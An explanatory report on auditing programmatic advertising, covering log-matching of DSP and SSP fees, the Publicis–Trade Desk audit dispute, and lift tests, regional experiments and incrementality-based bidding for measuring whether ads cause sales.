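Even when a real person sees an ad on a suitable page, a large part of the advertiser's payment goes to companies between the advertiser and the publisher. A financial audit traces the payment through those companies. The auditor collects log-level data (records of individual bids, wins, prices and placements) from the buying and selling sides, matches the two records of each ad view, and compares the amounts.

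### Two records of one ad view

On the open web, the buyer's record comes from the DSP. The seller's record comes from a supply-side platform (SSP), which runs the sale for the publisher. An audit goes roughly like this:

1. The auditor reads the contracts to learn which fees each company may charge, and on what amounts.
2. The advertiser asks the DSP for its logs, and the auditor asks the SSPs for theirs. The seller-identity files show which SSPs to ask.
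3. The auditor converts everything to one currency, one time zone and one unit of price.
4. The auditor pairs the records, ideally by a transaction identifier that both companies stored for the same sale.
5. The auditor splits the spending into its parts and checks them against the contracts and invoices.

Take a thousand views that cost $12 according to the DSP's log.

| Part | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
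|---|---|---|
| DSP's platform fee | $1.20 | DSP log |
| Data and verification | $1.20 | DSP log |
| Unexplained | $0.60 | The gap between the two logs |
| SSP's fee | $1.20 | SSP log |
| Publisher's revenue | $7.80 | SSP log |

The DSP's log puts the price of the media at $9.60, but the SSP's log shows only $9.00 coming in. The gap may be harmless, because the DSP might have logged a bid of $9.60 and then shaded it to $9.00 before sending it. If the invoice charges $9.00, the log is misleading but the advertiser lost nothing, whereas a charge of $9.60 means somebody kept the difference.

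### Why records fail to match

Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match records by site, ad size and time. Suppose an agent wins 30 views a minute on a news site, and the DSP's and SSP's clocks may differ by up to ten seconds in either direction. Each DSP record could then match about ten records in the SSP's log. Comparing hourly totals would avoid the problem, but only if the SSP's log shows which views belonged to the campaign.

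PwC found inconsistent and incomplete records when it carried out the *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) for ISBA, the British advertisers' trade body. One company recorded a time as 1581900137000, a count of milliseconds since 1970. Another wrote a date as 11.01.20, which means 11 January in Britain and 1 November in the United States. Companies listed prices in different currencies, pounds or dollars, and under different names. Some kept records of individual views, while others kept only totals, and the SSPs' data often lacked details that the DSPs had stored.

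Getting permission was just as difficult. Up to four companies had to approve the use of a single data set covering one part of one supply chain. The study took nine months longer than planned.

PwC set out to trace 267 million ad views that 15 advertisers had bought from 12 publishers between January and March 2020. It matched 31 million of them, or 12%. These publishers accounted for only 19% of the advertisers' views, so the matched records cover roughly 2% of what the advertisers bought. For the matched views, £100 of spending divided up as follows:

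| Part | Share of £100 |
|---|---|
| Agency | £7 |
| DSP | £8 |
| Ad serving, verification and data | £10 |
| Unexplained | £15 |
| SSP | £8 |
| Other seller-side technology | £1 |
| Publisher | £51 |

The unexplained £15 became known as the "unknown delta". PwC couldn't identify its source but listed possible causes, including hidden fees, bid shading after the auction, trading deals, currency conversion, resale between technology companies, and PwC's own estimates where data were missing. In individual supply chains, the unexplained share ranged from 0% to 86%, though most fell between 2% and 23%.

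The publishers' 51% is an average that weights all 290 supply chains equally, so a chain with a few thousand views counts as much as one with millions. Eleven of the twelve publishers received more than 51%, and the simple average across publishers is 58%. Publishers therefore probably received more than 51% of the money overall, at least among the advertisers and publishers studied. PwC expected the rest of the market to be worse, because the study covered well-known companies that had agreed to take part.

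The audit also found that SSP fees averaged about 14% of publisher revenue in the logs, but about 12% in the contracts. Later corrections to the bills might close that gap.

The unexplained share fell from 15% in the first British study to 3% in the second, in 2023. Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality* credits the fall to better access to logs. But *‘Unknown delta’* (Birmingham, 2023) reports that nobody could fully track 96% of ad views. Both figures can be right, because auditors can calculate the unexplained share only for the views they have matched. ISBA's *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency* calls the first study's 12% match rate a starker number than its 15% unexplained share.

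### What American advertisers' logs show now

The ANA's invalid-traffic figure of 0.1% comes from a quarterly benchmark based on logs. The benchmark grew out of ANA's 2023 *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*, which covered 21 marketers and $123 million of spending and found that 36 cents of each dollar entering a DSP reached consumers. The latest benchmark, for the third quarter of 2026, covers 23.1 billion ad views bought by 102 marketers.

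Digiday reports that $28.50 of every $100 went on transaction costs, mainly DSP and SSP fees and data. Another $19.10 bought views that no tag could measure, $8.90 bought ads that weren't viewable, and about 50 cents went to made-for-advertising sites and invalid traffic. The remaining $43.10 or so bought measurable, viewable ads with neither of those last two problems. This figure isn't comparable with the 51% in the British study, which counts everything publishers received, whatever the quality of the views.

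The method also differs. According to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), the breakdown comes from matching DSP logs with verification firms' logs. This is a good way to trace what happened to an ad after the agent bought it, but it doesn't compare the DSP's price with what the seller received. The published breakdown has no line for an unexplained remainder, and "seller revenue" is what is left after transaction costs. A hidden margin between the DSP and the SSP would probably be counted as seller revenue.

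The sample also depends on which marketers get permission to share their logs. In the first quarter of 2026, 86 marketers had asked their suppliers for logs, and 66 had received both the logs and permission to use them in the benchmark. If the 102 marketers in the latest edition include those still waiting, fewer than 102 contributed data. Suppliers with something to hide seem more likely to refuse, so the results may look slightly better than they should. The benchmark also leaves out agency, ad-serving and managed-service fees. If an agency first took the 7% found in Britain, $43.10 of every $100 entering the DSP would be about $40 of every $100 in the original budget.

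Transaction costs have risen for three quarters in a row, from 23.7% of spending at the end of 2025 to 28.5%. DSP charges drove the latest increase, including a one-point rise in the "DSP Other" category. The ANA advises advertisers to ask for an itemised breakdown, and this category is an obvious place to start.

Fees have also become a bigger part of the difference between advertisers. The ANA splits its sample into halves by the share of spending that reached good views. In the first quarter, the better half led by 21.9 percentage points, of which transaction costs explained only 2.4, and the ANA concluded that quality mattered rather than cost. In the third quarter, the lead was 23.6 points, and transaction costs explained 12 of them, taking 22.2% of the better half's spending and 34.2% of the weaker half's. The sample's members changed in between, so this may not be a trend. The better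 half bought on fewer sites and apps than the weaker half in the second quarter but on more in the third (63,420 against 37,653), which weakens the case for buying from fewer sites.

Advertisers usually have much less to reconcile on closed-loop platforms. The ANA's report lists which companies supply logs, and its entry for Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Pinterest, LinkedIn and X is "Unknown". Even if such a platform supplied complete logs, they would be one company's account of both sides of the sale.

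### A fee on a fee

Suppose a DSP charges a 15% fee. The fee on $100 of media is $15. If the campaign also carries $20 of other charges, such as data and optional features, and the DSP applies its rate to the whole $120, the fee rises to $18, which is 18% of the media cost.

An auditor can check whether the fee rises with the extras by comparing campaigns with different amounts of them, without access to the billing software. If a 15% fee comes to $21 on a campaign with $100 of media and $40 of extras, it is being charged on both. That would breach a contract that sets the fee at "15% of media cost", but "15% of spend" could include the extras or exclude them.

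Other billing problems increase the excess. Suppose $5 of the $20 went to a feature nobody had approved, and the seller received only $95 of the $100 charged for media, although the contract promised media at cost.

| | Billed | Owed | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | $100.00 | $95.00 | What the seller received |
| Data and features | $20.00 | $15.00 | A record of who switched each feature on |
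| Fee of 15% | $18.00 | $14.25 | The contract's definition of the fee |
| Total | $138.00 | $124.25 | |

The advertiser has overpaid by $13.75, about 10% of the bill. It could find the wrong fee by checking its invoices against its contract, and the unapproved feature by checking its account history, if the DSP keeps one. But it can't find the mark-up on media without records of what the DSP paid other companies.

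### The Trade Desk dispute

A dispute over all three kinds of charge became public in March 2026. The Trade Desk is the largest independent DSP, and the French group Publicis owns agencies that buy through it for their clients. Publicis had hired FirmDecisions, a media auditor within the Ebiquity group, to review The Trade Desk's fees. On 17 March, Publicis told some clients that The Trade Desk had failed the audit and that it could no longer recommend the platform.

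Asianet Newsable's *Why Did TTD Stock Tumble Today?*, relaying Adweek's report of the memo, lists what Publicis said the auditor had found:

- The Trade Desk had applied its DSP fee to additional charges.
- It had automatically enrolled Publicis and some clients in tools and billed them, without evidence that they had authorised this.
- It hadn't given the auditor the information needed to confirm that it passed on media and data at cost, without a mark-up, as the agreement required.

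The complaint about media and data costs was therefore that the auditor couldn't rule out a mark-up, not that it had found one. All of this is Publicis's account. Digiday reported that FirmDecisions declined to comment publicly.

The Trade Desk denied failing any audit. It said that sharing some of the requested data would breach its confidentiality agreements with customers and partners, and that it had offered alternatives. According to AdNews' *Publicis 'no longer recommends' Trade Desk* (2026), it added that some of these were "even more granular" than what Publicis had asked for. Asianet Newsable's *TTD Stock Downgraded By Stifel After Publicis Dispute* reports that its chief executive, Jeff Green, wrote that it would not disclose every client's bills to a single client because of "ambiguous audit rights". Publicis replied that none of the options resolved the issues (Rooprai, 2026).

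Confidentiality is a plausible reason to withhold some of the records. If an SSP bills a DSP one monthly sum for all its clients, the invoice needed to settle one client's question also contains information about the other clients' spending. An independent auditor could inspect the invoices under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the client's costs matched. Confidentiality is a much weaker answer to the other two complaints, because an auditor can check what a fee applies to, and who approved a feature, from Publicis's own contract and accounts.

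Ad buyers who spoke anonymously at an industry event disagreed about how well The Trade Desk discloses its fees. In Digiday's *‘Google doesn’t care that it’s terrible’*, one says that buyers have to combine three reports to see the full breakdown, and that the reports don't use the usual names for the charges. Another says the fees are visible to anyone who knows where to look, and that support staff helped find them. A third complains that The Trade Desk includes one of its marketplaces in every campaign by default, and that buyers have to untick it in three places. A default like that could easily lead to a charge that the DSP considers disclosed but the client considers unauthorised.

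About a week after the memo, Omnicom, another large agency group, told clients that one of the Big Four accounting firms would audit The Trade Desk, according to Mediaweek's *Omnicom orders Trade Desk audit after Publicis review*. The Trade Desk said Omnicom's analysis and reviews had found no issues, apparently referring to existing checks, since the new audit had only just been announced. Omnicom declined to comment, according to Campaign Asia's *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audits ‘have not identified any issues’*.

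Publicis and The Trade Desk settled on 12 June. Their joint statement said they had addressed the differences identified in the audit and that Publicis could recommend the platform again. Digiday's *Publicis and The Trade Desk settle their dispute* notes that they gave no further explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether any client got a refund or whether the fee now applies to a smaller base. In *The shifting tides behind Publicis and The Trade Desk's détente* (2026), sources told Digiday that the two companies had read the contract differently. A disagreement over the contract fits the fee-on-fee complaint well, but would hardly explain missing evidence about media costs.

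The Trade Desk's shares fell 7.4% on the day of the memo and more than 5% the next day. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $736 million, 0.5% lower than a year earlier, according to Digiday's *The Trade Desk debuts Open Measurement*. The dispute may have contributed, but the company also faces strong competition from Amazon.

### Audit rights and who hires the auditor

An advertiser that buys through an agency may have no contract with the DSP. The Trade Desk's *Publicis agency vendor access terms* make an outside vendor's access to account data subject to a 2018 agreement between The Trade Desk and Publicis Media. An advertiser without its own contract depends on the audit rights its agency negotiated. The ANA recommends that advertisers consider direct supplier contracts that include access to log-level data.

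A useful audit clause has to settle in advance the points that stalled the Publicis audit. It should define the amount each percentage fee applies to and require a named person's approval for any paid feature. If the DSP promises to pass on costs "at cost", the clause should say which supplier records the auditor may inspect and how the auditor will protect other clients' data. It also needs to say how long the DSP must keep its logs, because the auditor can't inspect them once they're deleted. A June 2026 survey in ANA's *Research Reports* found that 70% of marketers had updated their agency contracts within two years, but a newer contract doesn't necessarily have better audit rights.

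The choice of auditor can itself be disputed. The Trade Desk said it stands by contractual audit rights based on "customary accounting procedures", gave the Big Four as an example, and criticised the choice of FirmDecisions. A large accounting firm may be better at handling confidential records, while a media specialist may know better where a DSP can hide a fee. The contract could name several acceptable firms before a dispute arises.

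The Trade Desk also cited its SOC 1 report, an independent review of the controls behind its reporting and billing. Such a review can show that a billing system applies its rules consistently, but a system that always charged 15% on $120 could pass even if one client's contract allowed 15% on only $100.

Whoever pays the auditor usually decides what it examines. In the British study, the advertisers paid a flat fee, but the work cost many times that, and PwC seems to have absorbed much of the difference. Few advertisers can count on such a subsidy. Publicis, which commissioned the audit of The Trade Desk, had its own commercial interests. The Trade Desk's OpenPath product connects the DSP directly to publishers, and Digiday reports a widespread view that OpenPath threatens the margins agencies earn from choosing supply routes. Digiday's *Publicis vs. The Trade Desk isn't really about transparency*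 presents the dispute as a fight over who keeps the margin. That would give Publicis a reason to press its complaints hard, but it doesn't make them false.

Agencies also profit from "principal" buying, in which the agency buys ad space itself and resells it to its clients. If it pays $6 for space and sells it for $9, even a perfect audit of DSP fees may miss the $3 markup. The ANA's benchmark excludes agency fees, and the British study covered only arrangements in which the agency disclosed its costs. An advertiser that audits its DSP should therefore audit its agency too, using an auditor the agency didn't choose.

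Agency groups increasingly own the technology as well. Rijo (2026) reports in *Publicis faces five years of FTC oversight to close $2.2bn LiveRamp deal* that the FTC is letting Publicis buy the data company LiveRamp on condition that clients of rival agencies keep neutral access. The order requires SOC 2 audits every six months, but these cover matters such as data security, so an advertiser couldn't use them to check whether its fees were right.

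Courts can sometimes require companies to share records that their contracts don't. Rijo (2026), in *Unsealed ruling orders Google to open AdX and DFP to Prebid*, reports that the remedies ruling in the federal ad tech case orders Google to connect its exchange and ad server to Prebid, open-source auction software, and to share bid data. The ruling also imposes a technical monitor for six years. The monitor checks that Google obeys the order, so an advertiser that wants to check its own bill will still need an audit clause.

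### When every dollar adds up

A financial audit can account for all the money without showing whether the bids served the advertiser's goal. In the earlier example with a $1,200 budget, one agent bought 120 conversions when 160 were available. An auditor could match every dollar it spent to a seller's receipt and a correct fee without detecting the shortfall of 40 conversions.

The distinction is less clear when a DSP charges for better bidding. One of the buyers at the industry event said that every DSP now sells a bid optimiser and charges only if it saves money, and asked whether the DSPs could prove the savings in logs. Suppose the optimiser's fee is 20% of the saving. It pays $7.50 for a view and reports that it would otherwise have bid $10, so it claims a saving of $2.50 and charges 50 cents. If the advertiser's previous agent would have bid and paid $8, the real saving was 50 cents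 and the fee should have been 10 cents. The auditor can confirm the $7.50 from the seller's log, but there is no record of the $10 bid because the optimiser never placed it.

The advertiser can estimate the saving by switching the optimiser off in a random half of its campaigns and comparing the two groups. Another buyer at the event said that costs rose by 10% to 15% in some smaller campaigns when they tested Kokai, The Trade Desk's newer buying platform. This is one anonymous account with no information about conversions. Views that cost 15% more would have been worth buying if they had produced 30% more sales.

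## Measuring whether the agent's purchases caused the reported sales

An ad's effect on sales is as hard to observe as a bid optimiser's savings, because an advertiser can see who bought after seeing an ad but not which of those buyers would have bought without it.

Platforms use attribution, a rule that credits a sale to an ad the buyer saw or clicked earlier. According to Jon Loomer (2025), Meta's default rule credits an ad if the person buys within seven days of clicking it or one day of seeing it. Meta also counted likes, shares and saves as clicks, according to PPC Land's *Meta restricts attribution windows and data retention in Ads Insights API*, before it redefined clicks in March 2026.

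Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 and reports 1,000 attributed conversions, or $10 each. The platform has withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group, which is the same size as the group that could see them. Whether or not an ad got the credit, 5,000 people bought in the group with ads and 4,700 in the control group. The ads therefore caused about 300 sales, and the other 700 attributed conversions would have happened anyway. Each incremental conversion cost about $33.

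If the advertiser earns $25 per sale before advertising costs, the attributed figures imply a profit of $15,000. In fact the campaign lost $2,500. Lewis and Wong (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, write the condition for a profitable ad as

$$\frac{c}{\beta} < \pi ,$$

where $c$ is the cost of showing the ad, $\beta$ is the increase it causes in the expected number of conversions, and $\pi$ is the gross profit per conversion. The number of people who would have bought anyway doesn't appear in the formula. Three hundred extra sales are worth the same to a shop that would have sold 1,000 items as to one that would have sold 10,000.

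### Why the agent looks for people who would buy anyway

An agent with a target CPA of $10 bids according to how likely a person is to produce an attributed conversion. The following example compares two kinds of shopper and assumes that the ad gets credit for every purchase by someone who saw it.

| | Left something in the cart | Never visited the site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 10% | 0.5% |
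| Chance of buying with the ad | 11% | 2% |
| Agent's bid to reach the person | $1.10 | $0.20 |
| Cost per incremental conversion at that price | $110 | $13 |

The ad has more effect on the newcomer, but the agent bids more than five times as much for the shopper with the cart.

The attribution rule is therefore part of what the agent optimises. According to Google's *About attribution models*, the model an advertiser chooses affects how target CPA and target ROAS strategies optimise bids, so an advertiser that changes the rule to get a more sensible report also changes what its agent buys.

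Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. If someone sees an Instagram ad, searches for the brand and clicks a search ad, a rule that credits the last click gives Instagram nothing. Meta's *Building a suite of truth* compares 307 experiments by 54 advertisers with the results of rule-based attribution. At the median, the rules gave other channels credit for 31% of the conversions that Meta's ads had caused. Meta has a commercial interest in that finding, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the search agent's figures may include sales that other ads caused.

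An advertiser can find some of the double counting without an experiment. If it made 1,000 sales while Google claimed 800 and Meta claimed 700, at least 500 of those claims are duplicates. The arithmetic doesn't show which platform deserves the credit.

### Lift tests with a no-ad group

A lift test compares people who can see a campaign with people who can't. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, describe how Meta runs one:

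1. Meta randomly assigns people to a test group or a control group.
2. The delivery system treats both groups the same way, including running the auction.
3. If the campaign's ad wins a place in front of someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad.
4. Meta compares conversions across everyone in each group, including people who never saw the ad.

The last step matters because comparing only the people who saw the ad with the whole control group would bring back the original problem. The agent chose those people for being likely to buy.

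The test assumes that people in the control group don't see the ad through a second account or hear about it from friends, and that Meta matches purchases to people equally well in both groups. The test withholds only the tested campaign from the control group, so they may see an ad from another of the advertiser's campaigns instead. In that case, the test measures what this campaign adds to the others. The test can also count fake conversions as incremental, because a bot that fills in a form only after clicking an ad will do so only in the test group.

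Lift tests need a lot of people. If 1% of people buy without the ad and the ad raises that to 1.05%, an advertiser needs about 640,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That assumes everyone in the test group sees the ad. If only 20% do, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the test needs nearly 16 million people in each group.

Even for the campaign in the opening example, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% margin of error on its 300 extra sales is about 193, so an incremental conversion could have cost from $20 to $93. The best estimate is a loss of $2,500, but the test can't rule out a profit.

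Google announced in *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) that a test that might once have cost over $100,000 could now cost $5,000. If the campaign in the example were halved to $5,000, the estimated extra sales would be 150, plus or minus about 136, so the cost per incremental conversion could be anywhere between $17 and $370. Google says that better statistical models give conclusive results up to 50% more often. It also planned to let advertisers choose the confidence level, and a lower level makes more results "conclusive" without adding evidence.

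The platform controls assignment to the test and control groups and usually counts the conversions too. The advertiser loses the sales that ads would have produced in the control group, which is one reason tests are rare. Google says most advertisers run one or two a year, so an agent can buy for many months under conditions that no test has covered.

Advertisers can sometimes randomly assign people themselves. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes a system that turns every audience an advertiser sends to an ad platform into an experiment. The advertiser splits its list at random, sends one part to the platform and compares the later purchases of both parts. This works only for people the advertiser can already identify, and the advertiser also has to stop the platform from reaching the rest of the list through other targeting.

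### Regional experiments and switching ads off

In a regional experiment, the advertiser picks areas at random, stops the campaign there and compares total sales with those in other areas. The advertiser needs no data on individuals and can use its own sales records, so the platform controls neither which areas are chosen nor how sales are counted. Total sales also include purchases that attribution misses, such as when an ad for a brand's own website leads someone to buy the product at another retailer, provided the advertiser can get that retailer's sales figures by region.

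When an advertiser stops ads in some regions and compares sales there with sales elsewhere, it has to assume that sales in both groups of regions would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that few people see ads in one region and shop in another. It also has to cut the budget in proportion. If it stops ads in half the country but keeps the full budget, the agent may spend all of it on the other half, and the test will measure a campaign twice as intense as usual.

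The sample size in a regional test is the number of regions, however many people live in them. Suppose sales growth varies between regions by 5 percentage points for unrelated reasons, and the ads account for 2% of sales. The advertiser needs about 100 regions in each group to detect the ads' effect, and the United States has only 210 television market areas, the usual unit for such tests. Pairing regions with similar past sales reduces the number needed.

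An advertiser can also randomise products. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) describes a test of a new bidding algorithm for shopping ads. The advertiser grouped products using a year of search reports and randomised whole groups, to limit the effect of the new bids on products still using the old ones. It then compared how profits changed over two weeks in which the groups' spending was closely matched. This test can show which bidding method earns more, but not how much the ads add compared with running no ads.

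The simplest design is to switch the ads off everywhere and watch sales. The advertiser controls this completely, but must assume that nothing else changed at the same time, and customers may still be responding to ads they saw before the switch-off. If daily sales average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, comparing two weeks with ads to two weeks without can reliably detect a drop of about 5%, which is larger than the effect of most single campaigns on total sales.

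eBay ran the best-known test of this kind in 2012. It stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and kept them on Google for comparison. The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that unpaid search results recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. People who typed "eBay" were going there anyway.

A regional test of eBay's other search ads produced an estimated return of minus 63%, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, a dollar of advertising brought back about 37 cents. The ads won over new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, whose purchases the ads barely affected. Lewis and Wong say that using attributed clicks to set budgets has caused what they call a massive misallocation.

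### Can statistics replace the control group?

Experiments are expensive, so analysts often try to estimate the same effect from ordinary campaign data by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. After an earlier comparison based on 15 Facebook experiments, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this on 663 of them. The median experiment had 7.3 million users and lasted 30 days. The researchers set the control groups aside, estimated the effects with two statistical methods and compared the answers with the experiments. (Moakler works at Meta.)

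| Median increase caused by ads | Experiment | Machine-learning method | Matching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If 1,050 people who saw an ad made a purchase, and the ad increased purchases by 5%, it caused 50 of those purchases. If the increase was 24%, it caused about 200.

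The methods failed even with over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than an outside auditor could normally get. Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure to missing data. The delivery system uses details of each auction to choose who sees an ad, and platforms typically don't store those details for later measurement. The methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, where an agent is most likely to spend money on sales that would have happened anyway.

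*Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026) simulates a market in which each dollar of advertising brings in $4.20. A marketing mix model, which estimates the effect of ads from how spending and sales move together over time, estimated $10.66. Even when the researchers gave it the true outside causes of sales, it estimated $8.45. The researchers are promoting an alternative method, but that method also needs experiments. It uses changes in regional sales after ads stop and restart to estimate how quickly the effect of ads fades and how returns diminish as spending rises.

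A more promising shortcut is to learn from many past experiments. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) trains a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict a campaign's incremental conversions per dollar from its features. On campaigns outside the training data, the model explained 88% of the variation, compared with 19% for seven-day last-click attribution. The difference was smaller for practical decisions, where the model disagreed with experiments on 8% to 12% of campaigns and last-click attribution disagreed on 12% to 20%.

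*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) similarly combines experiments with models that can allocate credit more widely. According to the paper, attribution models trained only on observational data may give biased estimates.

### Lift tests, A/B tests and divergent delivery

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two versions of a campaign. Unlike lift tests, they have no group without ads. The delivery system then selects a different audience for each version, which researchers call divergent delivery.

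Burtch and colleagues measured how much the groups differed by comparing 86 characteristics of the people in each, including 72 numbers that Meta's ad system uses to summarise a user. If the groups differ only by chance, about 5% of the comparisons should be statistically significant. The researchers also counted differences larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful gap.

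| | Number of tests | Significant differences | Large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift tests | 3,204 | 5% | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 25% | 22% |
| A/B tests for awareness, with matching settings | 612 | 18% | 5% |

The lift tests showed no meaningful imbalance, so advertisers can use a lift test to judge the agent. The test covers the agent's choice of audience, and the control group contains the same kinds of people the agent would have chosen. The result applies to that audience, which another platform's agent might not be able to reach.

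An A/B test can't isolate the effect of an ad's content if the system chooses who sees each ad. Suppose two ads are equally persuasive, but the system shows the first mostly to people who buy 2% of the time and the second to people who buy 1% of the time. The first will appear twice as good. This may not matter to an advertiser that only wants to know which campaign will report more conversions, but it would be wrong to conclude that customers prefer the first ad's slogan.

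Meta's A/B tests are also a poor way to compare two bidding strategies, because they count only attributed conversions. If one strategy gets 1,000 attributed conversions, 300 of them incremental, and the other gets 600, 400 of them incremental, the A/B test ranks the first higher, even though the second caused more conversions. The advertiser needs a lift test in which each strategy has its own control group.

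Burtch and colleagues argue that careful settings can greatly reduce differences between the people who see each version of an ad in an A/B test. Both versions should have the same target audience, budget, schedule and manually chosen placements, and the system should aim to reach as many people as possible, showing each person the ad about once. Only three tests in the main sample came close to these settings, and they showed no imbalance between the groups. Seventeen older tests and one new experiment gave similar results.

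Burtch and colleagues report that critics, including Braun and Schwartz, think experimenters have too little control over targeting to isolate the effect of an ad's content. In a 2025 post, the experimentation specialist Ron Kohavi told readers not to trust A/B test results from Google Ads or Meta. Critics had also found imbalance in an earlier attempt at a cleaner design, and Burtch and colleagues attribute that imbalance partly to automatic placement.

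Three of the five authors are full-time Meta employees who own its stock, and Burtch works there part-time. Their finding about ordinary A/B tests supports the critics, so the conflict of interest matters more for the reassuring results. Outsiders can check balance only on age and gender, not on the 72 numbers. Donati and Song (2026) had this problem in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, when they followed the advice for an experiment on about a million Facebook users. They limited each person to one view and checked balance on gender, age, and delivery measures such as cost.

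The recommended settings also turn off most of what a bidding agent does. Among tests with matching settings, those that aimed for conversions had the highest rate of significant differences in the study, at 32% of comparisons. An advertiser can therefore get a reasonably clean comparison of two ads by telling the system not to look for buyers. However, the ad that does better in that test may not do better once the agent is choosing the audience again.

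### When the platform measures its own results

Balanced groups don't help if the platform miscounts the sales. In August 2025 Samujjal Purkayastha, a former product manager at Meta, alleged that it had overstated the returns of Shops ads, which lead to product pages inside Facebook and Instagram. According to PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* (2025), his complaint to a London employment tribunal makes three main claims:

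- Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue for Shops ads but not for its standard ads, which inflated returns by 17% to 19%.
- It subsidised Shops ads' bids by up to 100%, so they appeared more often.
- It didn't tell advertisers that it calculated the two returns differently.

According to the complaint, Shops ads performed no better than ordinary ads when the extra revenue was excluded. Meta said it was defending the case and that the allegations were without merit, according to Storyboard18's *Whistleblower claims Meta inflated Shops Ads performance* (2025). A judge dismissed Purkayastha's application for interim relief, a temporary order before the full hearing, in Employment Tribunals' *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025). The decision didn't settle the main claim, so the allegations remain unproven.

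An advertiser could use its own records to check for the alleged revenue error. If a customer pays $100 for a coat and $18 for shipping and tax, the platform should report $100, not $118. A lift test wouldn't correct the error, because the error would inflate revenue in both groups by 18%, and therefore the difference between them too.

A bid subsidy would be much harder to find. The advertiser would get extra views and sales, and a lift test would correctly measure them as incremental. But the result would reflect the subsidy as well as the ads, and might disappear when the subsidy ended. The advertiser would also draw the wrong conclusion about standard ads, which competed without it. To detect the subsidy, an auditor would need the bids that entered the auction.

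A regional experiment complements a lift test better than another platform report does, because it checks the platform's count of sales against the advertiser's own. If the platform's lift test finds 300 incremental sales and the regional experiment finds 100, sampling error or people crossing regional borders might explain the gap. If the two keep disagreeing in the same direction, the advertiser has good reason to ask how the platform matches sales to people.

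### Agents trained on incremental value

Instead of correcting the report afterwards, an advertiser could give the agent a better goal. Lewis and Wong, who worked at Netflix, propose bidding the gross profit per conversion times the ad's causal effect:

$$b = \pi\,\beta .$$

With a profit of $25 per sale, the shopper with the cart is worth 25 cents (a 1-point increase in the chance of a sale) and the newcomer about 38 cents (a 1.5-point increase). The agent now bids more for the newcomer.

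The hard part is learning $\beta$. Lewis and Wong randomise some bids and use the resulting differences in who sees ads to estimate the effect. This costs money because the agent must sometimes skip ad slots it rates as worth buying and buy others it rates lower. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards* (2022) adds that the effect depends on which ads the person has already seen. A second ad soon after the first may barely raise the chance of a purchase, or even reduce it.

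One advertiser rarely has enough data to measure how ads affect each kind of shopper. If measuring one average effect takes 640,000 people per group, measuring it separately for 100 kinds of shopper takes about 100 times as many. A large platform can pool tests from thousands of advertisers, and Meta does so in a setting called incremental attribution. Fred Leach, a Meta vice president, told AdExchanger that "no one can actually know which individual conversions are incremental". He explained in AdExchanger's *Meta Is Opening Up A Smidge More To Third-Party Attribution* that the system learns which campaign features were associated with more lift in past tests, then optimises towards them. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* describes the global release as a switch that uses data from past campaigns instead of a new control group.

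Meta reports an average improvement of 46% from 37 lift studies run between July and October 2024. The average leaves out studies that detected no significant effect in any group, so it doesn't describe campaigns whose ads had too little effect to measure. A few large gains can also dominate an average of percentages. If every study counts equally, one campaign that improved by 230% adds about six points to the average.

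*Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026), by Haus, a company that sells incrementality tests, uses experiments to compare the incremental return per dollar under the two settings.

| Period | Incremental setting's return relative to standard | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.10 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.43 |

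Meta's 46% comes from the start of the period when Haus found that the setting typically did worse. The two samples contain different advertisers, and Haus's interval for that year doesn't rule out a small advantage, but an advertiser who expected 46% would probably have got less. The setting may have improved since, though part of the change in results comes from the recent tests including more brands that sell only directly to consumers. The ratio was 1.38 for those brands and 1.02, practically no difference, for brands that also sell through other channels.

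These results concern a new objective rather than automation in general. Haus also reviewed 640 tests of Meta's ads and found mixed results when it compared automated Advantage+ campaigns with manual ones, according to Marketecture's *Meta Advantage+ & Incrementality*.

Training the agent on incremental value narrows the gap between what it buys and what the advertiser wants, but doesn't close it. The agent now optimises the platform's prediction of incremental conversions, and if the same model also produces the report, the report can't reveal the model's mistakes. The advertiser also needs to reset its target, because an agent that counts only incremental conversions can't meet a $10 target if each one costs $33.

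Agents also tend to buy ads for people whose response to ads the model overestimates. Suppose ads raise the chance of buying by 1 percentage point in each of two groups, but the model predicts 1.5 points for one group and 0.5 for the other. The predictions are right on average, but the agent buys ads for the first group, so its report overstates incremental conversions by 50%. Past experiments may not reveal the error, because most of the agents in them were optimising for attributed conversions and bought ads for a different mix of people. The advertiser needs a new control group, drawn while the current agent is buying.

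## Auditing language-model agents that plan and negotiate ad purchases

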